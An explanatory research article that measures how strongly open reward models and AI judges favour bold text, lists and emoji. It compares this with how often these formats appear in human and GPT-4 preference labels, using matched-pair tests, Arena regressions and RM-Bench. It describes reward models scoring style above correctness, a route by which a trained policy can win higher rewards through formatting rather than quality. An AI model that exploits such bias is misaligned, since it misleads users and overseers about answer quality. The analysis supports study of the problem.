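# How strongly reward models favour lists, bold text and emoji compared with how often these appear in preference labels

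## What does a reward model learn from, and what counts as relying on formatting?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its output, for tasks where nobody can write a rule for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can respond to users' questions. They then collect preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the first model, known as the policy, so that its responses score higher.

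The procedure changes how answers look as well as what they contain. Chat models write in Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses asterisks for bold type and a hyphen or number at the start of a line for a list. Lambert compares an early model's one-sentence advice on sleep with a richer modern answer that has headings, a numbered list and a bulleted list. Open reward models favour some of this formatting, bold text most of all, although few preferred responses contain any bold text. The models may have learned this preference from the judgements, or exaggerated a weaker one, and the obvious statistics can mislead about which happened.

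### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The label can come from a person or from a language model acting as judge. It doesn't record the reason for the choice, so the label is the same whether an annotator picked an answer because it was correct or because its list was easy to scan.

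Most reward models turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule that statisticians first used for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. If responses $A$ and $B$ to a prompt have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability of preferring $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

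The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into one number. Training shows it the preferred response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ and minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. When the preferred response is ahead by 2, the loss is about 0.13; when it is behind by 2, the loss is about 2.13. Nothing in this expression distinguishes content from form. Any property of the text that helps to separate preferred from rejected responses will lower the loss.

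Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Every response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. They also note that a public chatbot leaderboard ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, whereas a reward model's training set typically compares each response only once. One comparison is far too little to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model has to predict scores from features that many responses share. Formatting is an easy feature to use because the same asterisks appear in answers on unrelated subjects, such as cookery and tax law.

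### How the scores reach the policy

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The policy's weights do not change.

Offline DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs. It uses the loss above with an implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which measures how much likelier the policy $\pi$ makes response $y$ to prompt $x$ than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, scaled by a constant $\beta$. A separate reward model can supply the preference labels. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used one to rank five sampled responses per prompt, then paired the best with the worst.

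Iterative DPO repeats this in rounds. The updated policy writes fresh responses each time, and the reward model labels those.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model being trained, called the policy, generates responses, and the reward model scores them. PPO then updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, while penalising divergence from the starting model.

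The size of a formatting bonus matters as much as its direction. If a reward model adds 0.1 to the score of any response with a list, the bonus changes which response best-of-n sampling selects only when the scores are otherwise nearly equal. A bonus of 3 would override most differences in quality.

### One answer in four formats

Take a request for advice on keeping bread fresh. In plain prose the answer might be:

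> To keep bread fresh, store it in a paper bag, keep it out of the fridge and freeze any spare slices.

As a list:

> To keep bread fresh:
>
> - store it in a paper bag
> - keep it out of the fridge
> - freeze any spare slices

With bold text:

> To keep bread fresh, store it in a **paper bag**, keep it out of the fridge and freeze any spare slices.

And with an emoji:

> To keep bread fresh, store it in a paper bag, keep it out of the fridge and freeze any spare slices. 🍞

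The advice is the same in every version. The bold version adds four asterisks to the underlying text, and the emoji version adds one character. The list version drops an "and", replaces commas with line breaks and makes the steps easier to pick out, so even in this example, "only the format changed" is a little less true of the list than of bold.

Each of the last three answers forms a matched pair with the first, meaning two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the format under test. Real preference pairs seldom look like this. Zhang and colleagues give one example that does, from a task of assigning a headline to a news category. Both responses answer "Arts & Culture", and the preferred one sets it in bold. Their example for lists is more typical. Asked for five countries beginning with S, one model wrote an introductory sentence and a numbered list, while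 another wrote a single line separated by commas. The list was preferred, but it also named Syria and Serbia where the other response named Singapore and Senegal, so the preference may not be due to format alone.

### Prevalence, choice rate, win rate and reward margin

Prevalence is the share of responses, preferred or rejected, that contain a given format. Zhang and colleagues count it separately for preferred and rejected responses in several datasets.

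The choice rate is how often annotators preferred the formatted response when the other response lacked the format. It excludes all other pairs, which make up most of the data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) calculated this rate for list-style structure in a 2,500-pair sample of the data used to train several open reward models. When only one response had such structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

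The corresponding measurements for the reward model use matched pairs. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the formatted version scores higher, with ties counting as half. Zhang and colleagues built 200 matched pairs per format by collecting responses that contained the format and then removing it, and they consider a model unbiased if its win rate is near 50%. The reward margin is the difference in reward between the two responses in a pair. For a matched pair, it measures the bonus or penalty for the format.

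The win rate ignores the size of the margin. A reward model that adds 0.01 to every response with bold text and one that adds 5 both have a win rate of 100%. For the same reason, a win rate cannot be compared directly with a choice rate. If people choose bold text 80% of the time, only because of the bold, a reward model that has learned this perfectly gives bold text a positive margin on every matched pair. Its win rate is then 100%, even though it has not exaggerated people's preference.

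A reward model relies on formatting to the extent that changing the format alone changes the reward. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define this causally in *RATE*. For a prompt $x$, let $y_1$ be a response with a given attribute and $y_0$ the same response without it. The attribute's effect is the average difference in reward, $r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)$. They warn against the simpler method of subtracting the average reward of all responses that lack the attribute from the average for those that have it. In their example, the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos and sloppier formatting, so the simpler method would show an effect of sentiment even for a reward model that is insensitive to it.

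Matched pairs avoid this only to the extent that the two responses differ in nothing but the attribute being tested. A language model told to change only one attribute will often correct spelling too. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice, once to switch the attribute and once to switch it back, and compare the two rewrites, so that the stray corrections appear in both and tend to cancel. This works if the stray changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward adds to that of the attribute. A script can delete asterisks without changing anything else, but turning a list into prose is harder. Removing lists from responses that had them may also change the reward by a different amount than adding lists to responses that did not.

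### A rare format can predict the label well

Imagine 1,000 preference pairs with the following counts.

| | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where both responses have the format | 0 | 100 |
| Pairs where only the preferred response has it | 16 | 200 |
| Pairs where only the rejected response has it | 4 | 150 |
| Pairs where neither has it | 980 | 550 |
| Prevalence among preferred responses | 1.6% | 30% |
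| Prevalence among rejected responses | 0.4% | 25% |
| Choice rate | 80% | 57% |
| Margin that matches the choice rate | 1.39 | 0.29 |

Lists are roughly nineteen times as common as bold text among the preferred responses, yet bold text is much the better guide to the label. The last row follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose for the moment that the format is the only thing a reward model can see, and that it adds a fixed bonus $b$. If the formatted response won $w$ of the $n$ pairs in which the two responses differ, the total loss on those pairs is

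$$-w\log\sigma(b) - (n-w)\log\sigma(-b),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(b) = w/n$, or $b = \ln\frac{w}{n-w}$. For bold text that is $\ln(16/4) \approx 1.39$. This is the simplest case of a general result that Sun and colleagues recount: when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting a Bradley–Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

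The 980 pairs without any bold text do not affect the calculation, because the bonus cancels out when neither response has bold text, just as it does when both have it. A large reward for bold text can therefore be justified even if bold text is rare.

Prevalence does affect how certain the estimate is. Sixteen wins in 20 pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92% for the true choice rate, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.3 to 2.4. In a dataset a hundred times larger with the same proportions, the interval for the choice rate would shrink to about 78% to 82%.

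### When does reliance become amplification?

Amplification means that a reward model relies on a format more than the preference labels support. In the invented set, people chose the bold version in 80% of matched pairs. A reward model trained on that set would reproduce this rate if it gave bold text an average margin of 1.4 on those pairs. A margin of 3 would amplify the preference, because it would imply that people choose the bold version 95% of the time.

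The comparison requires score margins that can be converted into probabilities of preference. This is possible only if training tied margins to probabilities, as the Bradley–Terry loss does. Sun and colleagues observe that a reward model need only rank responses correctly to improve a policy, so a stretched or compressed version of the same scores can work as well. If a reward model was trained with an objective that doesn't tie margins to probabilities, a margin of 3 may be large or trivial.

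The choice rate also has a weakness, because it mixes the appeal of the format with the effect of anything that tends to accompany it. If stronger models wrote most of the responses with bold text, some of those 16 wins are due to better content. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a simplified policy trained with DPO. It splits the reward margin into a part from "core" features, which determine the preference, and a part from "spurious" features, which only correlate with it. A spurious feature can gain weight because it predicts the winner directly, or because it correlates with the core features and inherits some of their predictive signal. Both effects depend on the distribution of the training data, so adding more pairs of the same kind does not remove them.

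That analysis assumes that formatting, if it is the spurious feature, has no value to the person choosing, which is doubtful for lists. A reader may find three steps easier to follow on three lines, in which case part of the reward for lists reflects what the reader wanted. Researchers can estimate how large that part is by asking people to judge pairs of responses that differ only in formatting, since labels on ordinary pairs cannot show this.

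Variation in quality also makes the comparison unfair to the reward model. Suppose bold text adds exactly 1.39 to a response's score with annotators, and the other differences between two responses favour the bold one by 2 half the time and the plain one by 2 the rest of the time. Annotators then choose the bold response 97% of the time when the other differences favour it and 35% when they don't, or 66% overall. That overall rate alone implies a margin of only about 0.66, so a reward model that had learned the annotators' preference exactly would appear to favour bold text about twice as strongly as they do.

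## How common are lists, bold text and emoji in preferred responses?

Among the 700,000 preferred responses in RLHFlow-Preference, about one in seven contains a list, one in 42 bold text and one in 200 an emoji. The dataset is a cleaned mixture of eight or more open collections, and developers have trained several strong open reward models on it. Zhang and colleagues measured how common each format is in this dataset and three others.

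| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Bold: preferred / rejected | Lists: preferred / rejected | Emoji: preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixture | 700,000 | 2.40% / 1.74% | 14.99% / 10.77% | 0.49% / 0.61% |
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 49,865 | 7.61% / 4.54% | 38.84% / 31.67% | 0.73% / 0.62% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 42.76% / 16.78% | 61.73% / 49.96% | 1.99% / 1.40% |
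| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 3.15% / 2.62% | 34.52% / 27.88% | 1.08% / 1.00% |

The LMSYS-Arena data come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. More than 70 models wrote the responses. For UltraFeedback, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored every answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 prompts in which GPT-4 judges each model's response against one that GPT-4 wrote.

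Bold text is much more common in some datasets than in others. It appears in 2% to 3% of preferred responses in RLHFlow and UltraFeedback, in almost 8% of those that Arena users chose, and in 43% of those preferred in AlpacaEval. In every dataset, at least 15% of preferred responses contain lists and less than 2% contain emoji.

Zhang and colleagues themselves cite the counts above loosely later in their paper, where they say that bold text appears in fewer than 2% of responses and that lists are about 20 times as common. Averaged over preferred and rejected responses, bold text appears in 2.1% of RLHFlow and 2.9% of UltraFeedback. Lists are about six times as common as bold text in RLHFlow and about eleven times as common in UltraFeedback.

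The AlpacaEval row needs particular care because GPT-4 wrote one response in every pair. The 169,927 pairs cover 805 prompts, so each prompt has about 211 comparisons against GPT-4. If GPT-4's answers often contained bold text and usually beat those of weaker models, bold text would be more common in the preferred responses whether or not the judge favoured it. The gap between 42.76% and 16.78% therefore partly reflects which model wrote the winning answers.

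### From prevalence to choice rates

Prevalence alone does not give a choice rate, but it allows a rough estimate. Let $p$ be the prevalence among preferred responses and $q$ the prevalence among rejected ones. If the format of one response gives no information about the format of the other, the implied choice rate is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}.$$

For bold text in RLHFlow, only the preferred response has the format in 2.36% of pairs, and only the rejected response has it in 1.70%. That gives a choice rate of 58%. The same calculation for the other formats and datasets gives:

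| Implied choice rate | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | 58% | 59% | 45% |
| LMSYS-Arena | 63% | 58% | 54% |
| AlpacaEval | 79% | 62% | 59% |
| UltraFeedback | 55% | 58% | 52% |

The independence assumption is only approximate because both responses answer the same prompt. If the prompt asks for five countries, for example, both responses are likely to contain lists. Pairs with lists in both responses are therefore more common than the formula assumes, and pairs with a list in only one response are less common. The difference between wins and losses for lists in these one-sided pairs always equals $p-q$, so having fewer such pairs moves the choice rate further from 50%. In RLHFlow, assuming independence implies that 1.6% of pairs have lists in both responses. If the true figure were 5%, the choice rate for lists would be 63%.

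Even with no overlap, the RLHFlow rates would be about 58% for bold text, 58% for lists and 45% for emoji, so the estimates for that dataset are close to the weakest preferences that the counts allow. Bharadwaj and colleagues directly counted a higher rate, 65.5%, for list-style structure in different data, as one would expect if overlap is common.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model whose only input was one of these formats would best fit the RLHFlow data by adding about 0.33 for bold text, adding about 0.38 for a list, or subtracting 0.22 for an emoji. By these estimates, bold text is rarer than lists and predicts the label no better.

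An average over a whole dataset can also hide opposite tendencies. Zhang and colleagues counted how often only one response in a pair has a list in RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models. Among general chat prompts, only the preferred response has a list in 3.69% of pairs, and only the rejected response has one in 0.64%, a choice rate of 85%. Among safety prompts, the figures are 3.68% and 8.36%, a choice rate of 31%. A likely reason is that the right answer to a dangerous request is often a brief refusal, while the wrong answer sets out the steps. A handful of pairs can shift percentages this small, but the reversal makes sense. A reward model that gave every list the same bonus would be wrong about one group or the other.

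### Do people share GPT-4's liking for emoji?

In Zhang and colleagues' counts, the responses Arena users preferred contain emoji slightly more often than those they rejected, 0.73% against 0.62%, or roughly 364 responses against 309. The implied rate of choosing emoji is 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 58%, which is consistent with either indifference or a modest liking. The counts therefore give little support to the paper's conclusion that GPT-4 favours emoji and people do not.

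GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback favour emoji less than that, at 52%. The contrast between GPT-4 and people therefore depends on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 also wrote half of the responses. Of the four datasets, RLHFlow shows the clearest preference against emoji, which appear more often in its rejected responses than in its preferred ones. But RLHFlow mixes several kinds of annotator, so its single row of figures cannot show which of them disliked emoji.

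The wider claim that GPT-4 typically favours bold text and lists more strongly than people do has the same weakness. GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback imply that it chooses responses with bold text 55% of the time, compared with 63% for Arena users, and the two are level on lists. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 judged content more than format because it had to score four specific qualities. That may be right, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses.

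Comparing people with GPT-4 is fairer when both judge the same responses, as they do in MultiPref, a dataset of choices by human experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed this dataset. A language model decided which response in each pair had the more structured formatting. The paper's measure, strength, is in effect the share of pairs in which the annotator chose the more structured response minus the share in which they chose the less structured one. It was 0.22 and 0.23 for the two sets of expert choices, 0.25 and 0.26 for the non-experts, and 0.29 for GPT-4-Turbo. If one response in every pair was more structured, people chose it 61% to 63% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo about 65%. If some pairs were tied on structure, all these rates would be higher.

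GPT-4-Turbo favours structure slightly more than people do, and the non-experts are nearly as close to GPT-4-Turbo as to the experts. In Arena data, the strength for structure was 0.17, the highest of any trait Findeis and colleagues measured there. Greater verbosity came next at 0.16, so it is unclear whether voters were rewarding structure or length.

### Human votes once length is controlled

Preferred responses are longer than rejected ones in all four datasets that Zhang and colleagues counted. In LMSYS-Arena, preferred responses average 192 words and rejected ones 160. Longer answers have more room for lists and bold text, so in a simple count, some of the preference for length looks like a preference for formatting.

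LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) separates the two with a regression on Chatbot Arena votes. LMSYS, which ran the site, already used a Bradley–Terry model to give each competing language model a strength. It added the difference between the two responses in length, number of lists, number of headers and number of bold elements. Each difference enters as

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A-\text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A+\text{feature}_B},$$

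which LMSYS then normalised so that the coefficients are comparable. Before normalisation, a response with any bold text scores 1 against a response with none, whether it has one bold phrase or forty.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the regression. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

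| Regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 | – |
| 2024, formatting and length | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 | – |
| 2025, formatting, length, emoji and tone | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 | −0.004 |

Controlling for length cuts the coefficient for lists by about 70% and the one for bold text by about two thirds. The remaining effects of both are very small. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 50.5%. The figure is 50.8% for lists and 56% for length.

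The regression also estimates the strength of each language model, so the coefficient for bold text, unlike the raw counts, is not inflated merely because strong models use it. This removes much of the problem with AlpacaEval described above.

The regression may remove too much of the effect of lists. A thorough answer to a practical question is often both longer and easier to set out as a list, and the regression can't reliably separate the two effects. LMSYS calls its analysis observational and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. People's preference for lists could therefore be closer to 0.111 than to 0.031.

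The emoji result hardly depends on which other features are included. The coefficient is −0.004 with all of them and −0.005 when Chen and colleagues keep only emoji and tone, dropping length and formatting. Both versions include tone, and voters favoured positive and very positive responses. If emoji please people by making an answer seem friendlier, that effect may therefore be counted under tone. Apart from that, Arena voters appear indifferent to emoji. So Zhang and colleagues were probably right about people's preferences on emoji, although their own table is weak evidence for it.

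Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also found a preference for formatting on a different platform, a chat application whose users compared two answers during their ordinary conversations. Their preference rose with the length of an answer, the amount of Markdown and the loading time. The report combined all Markdown elements into one count, so its result cannot separate lists from bold text. It also notes that two models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned answers without consistent Markdown and tended to rank lower. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

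### Newer datasets

The models behind these counts date from 2024 or earlier, and formatting varies a lot between models. In an example from Findeis and colleagues, GPT-5.5 explains the abbreviation HTTP in very few words, while Claude and Mistral models use more bold text and emoji for the same question. How often lists, bold text and emoji appear in a dataset therefore depends on which models' responses it includes.

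Comparable percentages for later datasets are hard to find. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by human annotators of responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. The responses average 1,695 characters, against 1,483 in the previous version of the dataset. Longer answers from more recent chat models probably contain more Markdown, though this is inferred from length rather than counted. If they do, RLHFlow's 2.40% for bold text would understate how common it is in the data that newer reward models learn from.

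Arena Human Preference 140K, a set of Arena votes from April to July 2025, would allow a count of formatting in preferred responses, because every row records how much Markdown each response contains. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which announced the dataset, charts the style coefficients, which it describes as fairly stable over time, but not the share of responses with each format.

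*chatbot arena analysis* (Liu, 2026), a personal blog post, is the most detailed analysis of those votes by format. It fits a regression to about 98,000 votes using eleven text features, which do not include emoji. Word count is the strongest predictor of the winner, followed by bold text, and bullet points have a slightly negative coefficient. This main regression does not adjust for which model wrote the response, so it is weaker evidence than the earlier Arena analyses. When Liu looked only at contests between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, and paragraph structure and bullet points became more important. Much of the apparent preference for longer responses may therefore exist because stronger models write them.

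Voters also sometimes choose the shorter response when the longer one has at least as much Markdown. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,000 such pairs from the same Arena data, with the longer response at least 1.3 times as long as the other. Five open reward models agreed with the voters on 20% to 51% of these pairs. Because the voter went against the usual tendency in every pair, even a reward model with exactly the average voter's taste would get many of them wrong. The scores also don't separate the effect of length from that of formatting.

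## How do open reward models score a response when only its formatting changes?

A reward model can score the same response with and without formatting, so its formatting preferences are much easier to separate from length and content than those of Arena's voters, who can't be asked how they would have voted if a response had contained no bold text. When Zhang and colleagues ran this test on seven judges in 2024, six clearly favoured the bold version. Results for lists varied more, and emoji helped a response with some judges and hurt it with others.

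### The matched-pair test

Zhang and colleagues took prompts from the LMSYS-Arena data and generated answers with seven chat models of 6 to 9 billion parameters. They made the 200 matched pairs for each format by removing it from responses that contained it. The formats they tested were bold text, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure".

Four of the judges score one response at a time. FsfairX is a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on RLHFlow-Preference, and OffsetBias-RM is FsfairX trained further to counter several other biases. ArmoRM rates several qualities of a response and combines the ratings. Zephyr-Beta is a chat model trained with DPO, so its score is the implicit reward that DPO defines. The other three judges compare two responses side by side: GPT-4 Turbo, Skywork-Critic and a pairwise preference model built on Llama 3. All seven date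 from 2024 or earlier, and all except GPT-4 Turbo are open.

| Judge | How it judges | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Scores one response | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias-RM | Scores one response | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM | Scores one response | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Zephyr-Beta | Scores one response | 37.5% | 50% or 82% | 26.5% |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3) | Compares two | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
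| Skywork-Critic | Compares two | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Compares two | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |

With 200 pairs, the standard error of a win rate is about 3.5 percentage points near 50% and 1.5 points near 95%. ArmoRM's results for lists and emoji are therefore consistent with no preference. FsfairX's 68.5% for lists is more than five standard errors above 50%.

The paper gives conflicting win rates for Zephyr on lists, with 50% in the main results and 82% in an appendix breakdown (no ties, 18% losses). Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr as biased only towards exclamation marks and links, which fits the lower figure. The appendix also contains at least one other error, since its wins, ties and losses for Skywork-Critic on links add up to 109%. The breakdown implies win rates slightly different from the main results for GPT-4 Turbo on lists (71%) and Skywork-Critic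 on bold text (98.75%).

### Bold text, lists and emoji compared

The result for bold text is the most reliable of the three because deleting the asterisks leaves every word in place. Five of the seven judges scored the bold version higher in about 95% of pairs or more. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 89.5% of pairs, and OffsetBias-RM still did so in more than three quarters.

Zephyr is the exception, scoring the plain version higher in 62.5% of pairs. Its developers trained it on UltraFeedback, where bold text is slightly more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. The labels alone don't seem to explain the result, because Zhang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on UltraFeedback and found win rates of 89% for bold text and 92.5% for lists. That model started from Llama 3, while Zephyr started from Mistral, and their training pairs were not exactly the same.

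The way Zephyr's score works may also matter. Apart from a constant factor, DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the tokens in the response:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_0$ is the model before DPO, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. Extra asterisks add terms to the sum, so they can change the score even if bold text did not affect the labels. Emoji and affirmative openings also add tokens, and Zephyr gives lower scores to responses with either. Exclamation marks usually replace a full stop, and Zephyr favours them in 72% of pairs. Links don't fit this explanation, because they add many tokens and Zephyr still favours them in 58% of pairs.

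GPT-4 Turbo and FsfairX have similar win rates for lists but behave quite differently. GPT-4 Turbo rated 53% of the list pairs as ties, and in the rest it chose the list 89 times and the plain version 5 times. FsfairX had no ties, because a continuous score almost always differs at least slightly between two texts. Removing the list raised its score in 63 of 200 pairs, so the effect of a list depended on the answer it appeared in.

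Some of that variation may reflect how well each answer reads once its list is removed. A chat model had also used a list in all of these responses, presumably often because the content suited one, so a high win rate may not carry over to lists added where they aren't needed.

The judges' scores differ most for emoji. FsfairX gave the emoji version a lower score in 170 of 200 pairs, and OffsetBias-RM and Zephyr did so in more than 70%. The emoji version's 15% win rate with FsfairX is far enough below 50% to show a strong bias against emoji, although Zhang and colleagues describe the model as biased towards every format except emoji and exclamation marks.

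All three judges that compare responses side by side reward emoji, and none of the four that score responses one at a time clearly does. With so few judges, this could be a coincidence. If it isn't, training data may not fully explain why the judges differ. Developers have used RLHFlow-Preference to train both pairwise preference models and reward models, so the pairwise model in the table may have been trained on the same labels as FsfairX. Yet the pairwise model's win rate for emoji is 70.5%, and FsfairX's is 15%.

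Unlike bold text, emoji also change the tone of an answer. FsfairX, OffsetBias-RM and ArmoRM all penalise exclamation marks, with win rates between 28.5% and 38%, while the three side-by-side judges reward them. A reward model that gives chatty answers lower scores would penalise both emoji and exclamation marks without being sensitive to emoji in particular. Zephyr again behaves differently, penalising emoji but rewarding exclamation marks.

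### Can formatting outweigh content?

Formatting can change which of two different answers a judge prefers, but a win rate cannot show this. Zhang and colleagues give two examples, both with GPT-4 as the judge. In the first, both responses correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred the one with more rigorous notation, but switched to the other once it had bold text.

In the second example, about the last word anyone will utter at the end of the world, GPT-4 first chose a response that drew on religion and literature, then switched to the other response when that one had bold text and a numbered list. The formatted version also lost a sentence about the scientist who says "Oops", so formatting may not fully explain the switch. Two chosen examples also can't show how often such reversals happen.

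RM-Bench, a benchmark published in 2025, systematically tests how formatting affects reward models' scores. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. In chat, the incorrect response is a copy of the correct one with factual errors inserted. Unit tests determine which responses are correct in code, and known answers do so in maths. The safety prompts include 284 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 157 that only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

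The original responses are detailed and use Markdown. A language model rewrote each of them in two plainer styles, one detailed but without Markdown and the other short. Every style of the correct response then meets every style of the incorrect one, which gives nine pairings in three groups:

| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed, plain | Incorrect: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
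| **Correct: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The score is the share of pairs in which the correct response gets the higher reward, so guessing would score 50%. A reward model that rewards only correctness should score about the same in all three groups. One that favours longer or more formatted responses will score high on Easy and low on Hard.

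In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on about 75,000 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference, a widely used open dataset. They started from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, and averaged the results of five training runs.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Maths | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
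| Safety: should refuse | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Safety: should answer | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
| Overall | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

On the Hard chat pairs, the reward model preferred the response with factual errors 70% of the time. When the styles matched, it picked the correct response in 73% of chat pairs, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Style caused almost no errors on harmful requests, because a refusal and a compliant answer differ so much in content.

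We can roughly compare the effects of correctness and style if we assume that the reward margins in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread. In chat, the correct response then scores about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the incorrect one when their styles match, and the longer or more formatted style adds about 0.9. For maths, the figures are 0.3 and 1.0. Style has a larger effect than correctness in both domains, although each style figure is an average over three different contrasts.

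### How much of the Hard score is due to Markdown?

Two of the three Hard pairings compare a short correct response with a detailed incorrect one, so they test length, with or without Markdown. Only the third, which compares a detailed correct response in plain text with a detailed incorrect one in Markdown, comes close to isolating Markdown. The published Hard score averages all three.

We can learn almost nothing about the effect of Markdown from that average. The Gemma model's Hard score in maths, 21.4%, is the mean of its accuracies on three pairings, so its accuracy on the Markdown pairing could be anywhere from 0% to about 64%. At 0%, Markdown would outweigh correctness every time. At around 60%, the model would do as well as it does when the styles match, and length would account for the whole drop in accuracy.

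A fairer estimate would compare accuracy on the Markdown pairing with accuracy on the reverse pairing from the Easy group, where the correct response has the Markdown and the incorrect one is equally detailed but plain. The difference would measure how much Markdown affects the ranking. That figure would still combine the effects of bold text, lists and headings, and the language model that produced the plain versions may have changed more than the formatting.

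Some indirect evidence suggests that length matters more than formatting. Wang and colleagues calculated new weights for the training pairs that would improve the Hard score. Pairs tended to lose weight when the preferred response was longer, with a correlation of −0.23 between the difference in word count and the new weight. They also tended to lose weight when the preferred response had more bullets, numbered items or headings, but those correlations were only −0.06 to −0.08, and they almost vanished among the 17,029 pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words.

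Wang and colleagues concluded that their correction acted mainly on length. Formatting could still have contributed to the original Hard score, since a correction does not have to act on every cause of a problem.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. The method generates matched pairs of responses in different formats, then uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features inside a reward model that respond to the change, and suppresses them. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Wang and colleagues report that, across six reward models, this raised accuracy on the Hard group by up to 10.3 percentage points. If the suppressed features track Markdown and not length, Markdown causes a substantial part of the errors in at least some reward models.

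### Newer reward models on RM-Bench

The 2024 matched-pair results may not describe current reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a more recent series of open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its developers compared it with older models on RM-Bench, and Wang and colleagues reproduce the results. A selection follows, including results for two of the judges from the matched-pair test.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
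|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 83.9% | 73.2% | 56.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

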